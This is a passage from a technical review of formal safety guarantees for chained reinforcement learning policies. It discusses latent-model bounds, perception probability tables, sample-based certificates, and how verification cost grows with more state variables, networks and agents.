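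*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, the later version of this work, gives the estimates for two environments. One is a grid where adversaries either patrol or chase the agent. The other is ViZDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, where the agent sees a single frame along with its speed, angle and health.

| Direction of exit | Grid | ViZDoom |
|---|---|---|
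| Right | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Left | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Up | 0.496 | 0.379 |
| Down | 0.481 | 0.481 |

A theorem turns the loss into a limit on the difference between the policy's discounted value V in the simulator and its value V̄ in the model. If an episode lasts n steps on average,

|V − V̄| ≤ nL / (1 − γ)

Both values lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, even the lowest estimate in the table would give a limit of 32 for an episode of one step, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible difference between the values. To limit the difference to 0.1 for episodes of 100 steps, L would have to be at most 0.00001. However good the model is, the estimate can't get that low in a room full of randomly moving adversaries unless the latent states hide almost all of the randomness. Delgrange and colleagues name tighter bounds as future work.

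### From one room to the next

During training, the agent starts at an entry position chosen uniformly at random from those available, and the simulator places the adversaries arbitrarily. In the complete environment, the previous policy and the planner's choices determine how the agent enters a room. The loss measured in training may therefore have little relevance to the states that occur later. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the new entry distribution by running the policies in random order in the complete environment. They record the states in which the agent enters rooms and train another network to reproduce the distribution of those states.

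The planner then works on a graph whose nodes record the current room and the previous one, much like the finite model of Cipollone and colleagues. For each possible exit, it takes the policy's value in the latent model, averaged over the estimated entry states, and chooses the route with the highest product of these values. Multiplication is also correct for discounted values, because γⁱ × γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ.

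The guarantees for single rooms carry over to the whole environment if training has covered all the states that later occur in each room. The bound on the difference in values then includes the error in the entry distribution and the average transition loss multiplied by a constant. In the 2024 version, this constant depends on the factor by which any entry state is more or less likely in use than in training, raised to the power of the number of states. A factor of only 1.01 in a room with 1,000 states gives a constant of about 21,000. The later paper proves that a suitable constant exists without giving its size.

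The planner's model also assumes that the entry state depends only on the door. In the experiments, adversaries move between rooms and the agent's remaining lives carry over, so what happened two rooms earlier can still affect the entry state.

### Predicted and observed success

The training grid had nine rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, and 11 adversaries. The rooms are similar enough for one policy per direction to serve all of them, so the program trained 4 policies instead of 36. A single policy trained on the whole grid with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, struggled to reach the target, even though it had three lives instead of one and five times as long for each attempt as the room policies.

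Delgrange and colleagues then used the four policies and their latent models unchanged in larger grids with more adversaries. For ViZDoom, they kept the eight rooms and raised the initial number of adversaries from 8 to 20. Each observed value averages 30 runs of the controller, repeated with different random seeds.

| Environment | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
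|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 1 life | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 3 lives | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 3 lives | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 5 lives | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 47 adversaries, 7 lives | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| ViZDoom, 8 adversaries | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
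| ViZDoom, 14 adversaries | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 20 adversaries | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In ViZDoom, two of the three predictions are within about 3 per cent of the observed value, and the third is 26 per cent too high. The predictions are based on the simulator's images and a few other readings, without any equations for the game. None of the certificates in the previous section could have been produced this way.

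*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* describes its grid predictions as consistent with observation because they lie between the observed discounted value and the observed success rate. But the success rate isn't discounted, so only the last two columns are comparable. The predictions exceed the observed discounted value in every row, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate. They are too high by a factor of 1.8 in the first row, between 20 and 45 in the next three, and about 760 in the last.

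The second row gives a clue to the cause. A value of 0.434 is possible only if some runs reach the target within 83 steps, but the observed figures imply that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. The handling of lives may also contribute to the error. If the model draws a new number of lives at every door, an agent that has lost two lives in one room may get them back in the next. This would fit the smaller error in the row with a single life, but the papers report no test of it.

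In ViZDoom, the success rate of the same policies fell from 89 to 39 per cent as the number of adversaries rose from 8 to 20. No amount of testing with 8 adversaries would have predicted this drop. The planner's prediction also fell, presumably because the researchers had re-estimated the entry states.

### Perception that varies with the light

Some systems are unknown only in part. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, study an experimental aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. It uses TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates quantities such as the aircraft's heading from camera images. The controller and the aircraft's motion are easy to model, while the camera and the network are not, so Watson and colleagues replace those two with a table of probabilities. For each state s, they take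 a set of pictures recorded in that state and count how often the network gives each output y:

α(s)(y) = number of pictures with output y / total number of pictures

The table, the controller and the equations of motion together form a finite random process, and a model checker can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line. The size of the network does not affect this calculation.

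TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of pictures taken in bright light but 53.87 per cent of those taken in the dark, so Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition. They then divide the journey into *scenarios*, each combining one condition with a fixed number of steps. In their other case study, a simulated racing car with a laser sensor, the scenarios are straights, left turns and right turns, much like the track segments of Ivanov and colleagues.

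They summarise each scenario by a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of ending in each safe state from each starting state, and b gives the probability of an error from each starting state. An error is permanent. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

An invented example with two safe states illustrates the effect. Each cell gives the probabilities of ending near the centre, near the edge and in an error state.

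| Start of scenario | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 |
| Near the edge | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |

An aircraft that starts near the centre in bright light and then taxis into the dark has an error probability of 0 + 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.029. The product rule with one worst-case figure per scenario gives a success probability of at least 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so the error probability could be as high as 0.208. The matrix gives a much better result because it tracks where the aircraft is at the handover. This requires a finite list of states shared by all scenarios, whereas the high-level model of Neary and colleagues needs only one number per subtask.

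Given b, a linear program can find the worst distribution of starting states within given limits, or all the distributions that keep the error probability below a chosen value. Watson and colleagues also derive rules that give an upper bound on the error probability when the order of scenarios in a journey is unknown. The bound depends on the number of scenarios and holds for every order.

The calculation is exact for the table, so its weak point is the data. If none of 300 pictures taken in a state produces a particular misreading, the table gives that misreading a probability of zero, although its true probability could be as high as 1 per cent. The process also draws each step's output independently of the previous one, but a reflection or a skid mark may mislead the network for as long as it stays in view. At an accuracy of 91.25 per cent, five independent errors in a row have a probability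 of about 1 in 195,000. If a single cause produces all five, the probability could be almost as high as that of one error, which is 1 in 11. Such sequences of errors endangered the rover of Lin and colleagues.

### Rare failures and changed conditions

Sampling can handle images, networks of any size and dynamics that nobody can write down, but the number of runs limits how low a failure rate it can establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million runs, an engineer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, a single real robot would need nearly six years. A computer that simulates a thousand runs at a time would need about two days, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

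More runs do not help if the test conditions differ from the conditions in which the controller will be used. Suppose an aircraft controller never fails in daylight but fails in half of all runs at night, and 1 per cent of the test runs take place at night. Its failure rate under the test conditions is 0.5 per cent, so it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If it does, the engineer would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent of runs. This is true under the test conditions but not on a night shift, when the controller fails in half of all runs.

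Engineers can allow for a change in conditions if they know how large it can be. If no starting state or disturbance sequence is more than ten times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure probability is at most ten times as high. To keep it below 1 per cent, the tests then have to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure instead of 299. No factor is large enough for a situation that the tests leave out, such as a camera with a cracked lens. A worst-case proof also doesn't cover disturbances outside its limits, but those limits are written down, so an engineer can compare them with the machine's operating conditions.

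## Whether the guarantees hold beyond small environments

The racing car's chain of policies has a worst-case proof in an environment with four state variables, and the chain in the nine rooms has a probabilistic certificate in an environment with two. Both environments are simulated. A common drone model has twelve state variables, and some robots now run networks with millions of parameters. Whether the guarantees carry over to a larger task depends on why it is larger, because dividing a task into subtasks helps with some kinds of size and not with others.

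### Four kinds of size

A task can be large because it takes many steps, has many subtasks, has many state variables or needs a large network.

Dividing a task into subtasks helps most with scaling to more steps, because error in the reachable sets no longer builds up over the whole task. With fixed regions, a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many proofs, each no harder than before. If the same passages recur, as on the racetrack, the longer task needs no new proofs.

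Dividing a task into more subtasks can make an overall guarantee harder to obtain. Worst-case proofs can be chained without weakening the guarantee, but probabilistic bounds multiply, so each subtask in a longer chain has to be more reliable. A longer chain is also more likely to include a failed proof. If the verifier fails on one passage in five, independently of the others, it verifies all ten passages of a fixed route only about one time in nine. Alternative routes reduce this risk, as they did in the nine rooms.

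A subtask policy has less to learn than a policy for the whole task, so a smaller network may be enough. The racing car's subtask policies worked with 64 neurons per layer, while the single networks trained on a whole track failed even with 256. This saving is limited when the network has to interpret images. The camera policies in the labyrinth take 58,800 inputs at each step (140 by 140 pixels in three colours), whether the task is to cross one room or five.

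The number of state variables usually stays the same. A drone has a position, an orientation and their rates of change in every room of a building, and each proof has to cover all of these variables.

### Counting cells

Several of the methods above, including the games built from data, the exact backward sets and the supermartingale check, lay a grid over the state space. With 100 cells along each axis, n state variables give 100ⁿ cells. The times below assume a computer that checks a million cells per second.

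| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |

Dividing the task into subtasks does not offset this growth. If ten subtasks share a six-dimensional space of 10¹² cells equally, each still has 10¹¹ cells to check. Reducing each subtask to 10⁸ cells, the size of a four-dimensional task, would take 10,000 subtasks, and the total would still be 10¹². Proofs that cover only a small part of the space require checking fewer cells, but that number also grows quickly with dimension. A region ten cells wide along every axis has 10⁶ cells in six dimensions and 10¹² in twelve.

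Methods that compute reachable sets don't need such a grid, which let Shen and Chou handle 72 variables. But these methods often have to split the starting set to get useful bounds. Halving it along every axis produces 64 pieces in six dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

The dimension falls if a subtask can ignore some variables. For example, a robot might have four state variables for its wheeled base and six for its three-jointed arm. A grid over all ten has 10²⁰ cells. If the arm stays folded while the robot drives and the wheels stay locked while it reaches, the driving subtask needs 10⁸ cells and the reaching subtask 10¹².

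This works only if the ignored variables don't affect the others, or if the proof treats their effect as a disturbance with known limits, such as the sway of the folded arm on a bend. The entry set of the reaching subtask still covers all ten variables, so the engineer has to prove separately that the arm is folded when the robot arrives.

### How recent surveys judge the methods

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls scalability an "onerous crux" of formal abstractions, which are small models with a proved relation to the real system. The available algorithms either take a long time to build a compact model or quickly build one with so many states that using it takes a lot of computation. Certificates avoid the finite model, but finding one is also a problem. The usual loop trains a neural network as the certificate on samples and uses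 a solver to check it over the whole state space. Abate describes a recent variant that drops the solver and computes a PAC bound from the training samples. This makes the method easier to scale but replaces the proof with an estimate.

In their February 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues similarly consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model represents the environment faithfully. They rate reachability methods as more scalable, but researchers have demonstrated those that propagate sets mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

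The survey gives certificates the best rating for scalability, but this rating applies mainly to training them. A function trained on sampled states may violate its conditions between the samples. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* tests a safety filter based on such a function, and only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. Checking the conditions everywhere would restore the guarantee, but it would also bring back much of the computation that sampling avoids.

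In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues write that "scalability is the dominant bottleneck" in closed-loop verification. They found no standard benchmarks for it, so their comparison of tools covers only single decisions. Exact answers are slow to compute even for single decisions. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds to find all the states in which the network chooses an unsafe action. A sampling-based tool found 90.5 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

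They also argue that faster computers would not solve the whole problem. Most verification tools assume that a policy's action depends only on its current input. If a policy has memory, its action also depends on earlier inputs, so the verifier must determine which memory states can occur. If it includes impossible ones, it may report failures that could never happen.

Manganaris and colleagues describe formal methods for hierarchical or multi-agent policies as "far less explored" than those for single agents.

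### Larger networks

The most direct way to deal with a large network is to leave it out of the proof. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* does this by verifying only the controller that follows the planner's route, which has two layers of eight neurons, while the planner has millions of parameters. The paper also shows why verifying the planner itself is not feasible. For a much smaller planning network, with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit while the simulated runs stayed bounded.

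The guarantee is a worst-case proof that, on one fixed path, the vehicle avoids the obstacles and is inside the goal region at the last step. It covers every starting state in a small box and every disturbance within stated limits. Before deployment, the program samples paths from the planner and stores only those it can verify. When the planner later proposes a new path, the vehicle follows the most similar stored one. The planner therefore has less control over the vehicle's path, and its own proposals remain unverified.

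The selection matters a great deal. Every path in the stored library had a proof. In one simulated scene, a vision-language model drew 50 paths, and only 16 per cent of the runs were safe when the same controller followed them directly.

The largest test simulated a quadrotor with twelve state variables flying past a spherical obstacle for 100 steps, or five seconds. Its reachable sets took 36 minutes to compute. In two hardware tasks, a wheeled robot followed paths that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn from a photograph and a written instruction. The robot stayed inside the computed sets, which supports the model and its disturbance limits for those runs but can't show that they hold in general.

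The number of dimensions becomes a problem again if the vehicle may start anywhere in a large region. The reachable set around a single path then grows too large, so the program divides the region into a grid and verifies a separate path from each cell. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* says that this works best in low dimensions. The program can reuse the stored sets when the obstacles move, because the obstacles don't affect how the vehicle moves. Checking the old sets against the new positions takes about 0.12 seconds.

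### More state variables

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind the exact backward sets, normally solves its equation on a grid. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, replace the grid with a network V that is zero or negative in the states it classifies as safe. Let h(x) be positive in every forbidden state. The verifier has to prove two conditions for all x:

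V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0

The set is then an inductive invariant, so a system that starts there stays safe for ever.

The verification is exact, apart from rounding. It treats each ReLU in the network as either on or off. With 50 ReLUs there are up to 10¹⁵ combinations, although most networks use far fewer. Checking a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. Yang and colleagues therefore train the network so that neighbouring states tend to have the same ReLUs on, to leave fewer combinations to check. They also run a fast search for counterexamples along the edge of the safe set before each exact check. Corrections tend to shrink the set, so the training adds back permitted states that lead into it in one step.

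The program produced verified networks for all nine test tasks, which have two to six state variables. The six-variable task is a simulated robot arm with three joints. The equations include no disturbances, and where the motion or the safety limit is nonlinear, the proof applies to a network fitted to it. In eight of the nine tasks, the policy is a linear rule instead of a trained network.

The exception is a four-legged robot that walks past an obstacle to a goal under a neural policy. Its model has only five variables, which describe the robot's velocity and the positions of the goal and the obstacle. Such a robot typically has twelve leg joints, none of which appears in the model. A network fitted to recorded data predicts how the five variables change while the policy moves the legs. Ignoring the other variables reduces the model's dimension but makes the model less certain. Yang and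 colleagues acknowledge that their fitted models differ from real robots, and the proof doesn't cover that difference. If the robot stumbles in a way the network doesn't predict, the guarantee no longer applies.

The procedure can also run out of time, keep finding new counterexamples or end with an empty safe set. According to Yang and colleagues, the underlying difficulties persist as the dimension grows. For a chain of subtasks, each proof must show that the robot both stays safe and reaches its exit set, and their result would establish only safety.

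*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) reaches twelve state variables by accepting a guarantee based on samples. In its simulated race, a drone has to overtake an opponent on the way to a gate and stay out of the air pushed down by the opponent's rotors. Each drone has three position and three velocity variables. In the equations of motion, acceleration along one axis affects only the position and velocity along that axis, so the drone's motion splits into three small problems. The safety rule still links the axes, because the size of the forbidden area depends on the height difference between the drones.

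The program simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states, using the same control inputs for both states in a pair, and records the largest distance between paired states at each step. It then simulates the learned policy from a given state and certifies that state if the drone would still succeed when displaced by those distances. The certified set is conservative, so the program tries to extend it during flight. It simulates 158 starts in a ball around the nearest certified state and shrinks the ball until a batch contains no failures. The learned policy flies the drone inside the certified areas, and a model-based controller tries to steer it back from everywhere else.

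The number 158 comes from a standard formula for an error limit ε, a confidence of 1 − β and d unknown quantities:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives about 158. The stated guarantee is that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 10 per cent of all sampled states are both certified and unsafe. If the program certified only a fifth of the sampled states, up to half of the certified states could be unsafe.

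The choice of d = 1 is also doubtful. It fits a limit on the distance at one step, but the certificate needs the limits for all 30 steps to hold at the same time. With d = 30, the formula requires about 740 pairs. The local check is better supported, since 158 runs without a failure imply, at the same confidence, a failure rate of at most 4.3 per cent for a ball fixed in advance. Smith and colleagues point out that both limits apply to the states they sampled, not to the states the drone meets in a race.

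The program does not build a grid over all twelve dimensions, which would have 4 × 10¹⁵ points at 20 per axis. Instead, at each control step it certifies 468 points that differ only in two of the drone's position coordinates, given the opponent's current state. Even so, each round of calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, and the drone needs a new action every 100 milliseconds. The model-based controller was active in 38 per cent of the steps, and no guarantee applies outside the certified areas. Over 500 simulated starts, the combined system still succeeded more often than any of the alternatives tested. Smith and colleagues leave hardware trials to future work.

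### More agents

Each additional agent adds state variables. Twenty cars with four variables each have 80 in total, but most safety requirements concern only two cars at a time, so eight variables. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) builds on this structure. A high-level policy chooses a *skill* for each agent, and a low-level policy carries it out. Much like a subtask policy, each skill has a starting set, a terminating set and a time limit.

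Safety comes from *control barrier functions*. Such a function b is zero or positive in safe states, and the agent may only take actions that satisfy

db/dt ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the agent is to danger, the more slowly b may fall, and at the edge of the safe set it may not fall at all. At every step, each agent solves a small optimisation problem to find the best action that obeys this rule for all its neighbours and obstacles. The rule applies during training as well as afterwards, at every moment of every run.

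Finding a suitable b is the hard part. Suppose b is a car's distance from a wall in metres, and the car may approach at up to b metres per second. At five metres, it may drive at five metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by only two metres per second each second, it needs 6.25 metres to stop and hits the wall. This b is not a valid barrier function for that car, because it ignores the limits of the brakes. With several neighbours, one action also has to satisfy all the rules at once, and such an action may not exist.

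The guarantee also requires equations of motion for the agents, and each safety requirement must already hold when it takes effect. It doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task. A skill ends when its time runs out, even if the agent hasn't reached the terminating set, and the program may violate, for a penalty, the condition that draws the agent towards that set. Ahmad and colleagues report a success and safety rate of at least 95 per cent in simulated road networks with many agents. If any of the remaining runs ended in a collision, at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

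### From one verified flight to a chain

None of these larger studies verifies a chain of learned policies on hardware or in a high-dimensional simulation. The tracking controller looks like the best starting point, because its proofs already cover both safety and arrival with twelve state variables. A five-minute drone flight would divide into 60 five-second stretches. At 36 minutes per stretch, the proofs would take 36 hours on one computer, or 36 minutes on sixty computers in parallel. That time might fall much further, since Shen and Chou's later tool computed reachable sets for a twelve-variable drone in 0.14 seconds, though on a different task.

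It is still unknown whether the proofs for successive stretches can be chained together. Chaining them requires the reachable set at the end of each stretch to fit inside the starting box of the next in all twelve variables, but the existing proof only requires it to fit inside the goal region. If the controller leaves the drone's speed or tilt more uncertain at the end of a stretch than at the start, the starting boxes would have to grow from one stretch to the next and might never settle at a fixed size.

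Manganaris and colleagues see promise in *assume-guarantee contracts*, which specify what each part of a system guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Entry and exit sets are one such contract. Researchers have used these contracts for teams of agents but, according to the survey, not yet for learned policies at the scale practical robots need.

The survey also predicts that progress will come from carefully weakening the guarantees to handle larger systems. This would affect chains more than single policies, because the bounds in a chain multiply. If each of the 60 stretches had a success bound of 90 per cent, the bound for the whole flight would be 0.2 per cent.
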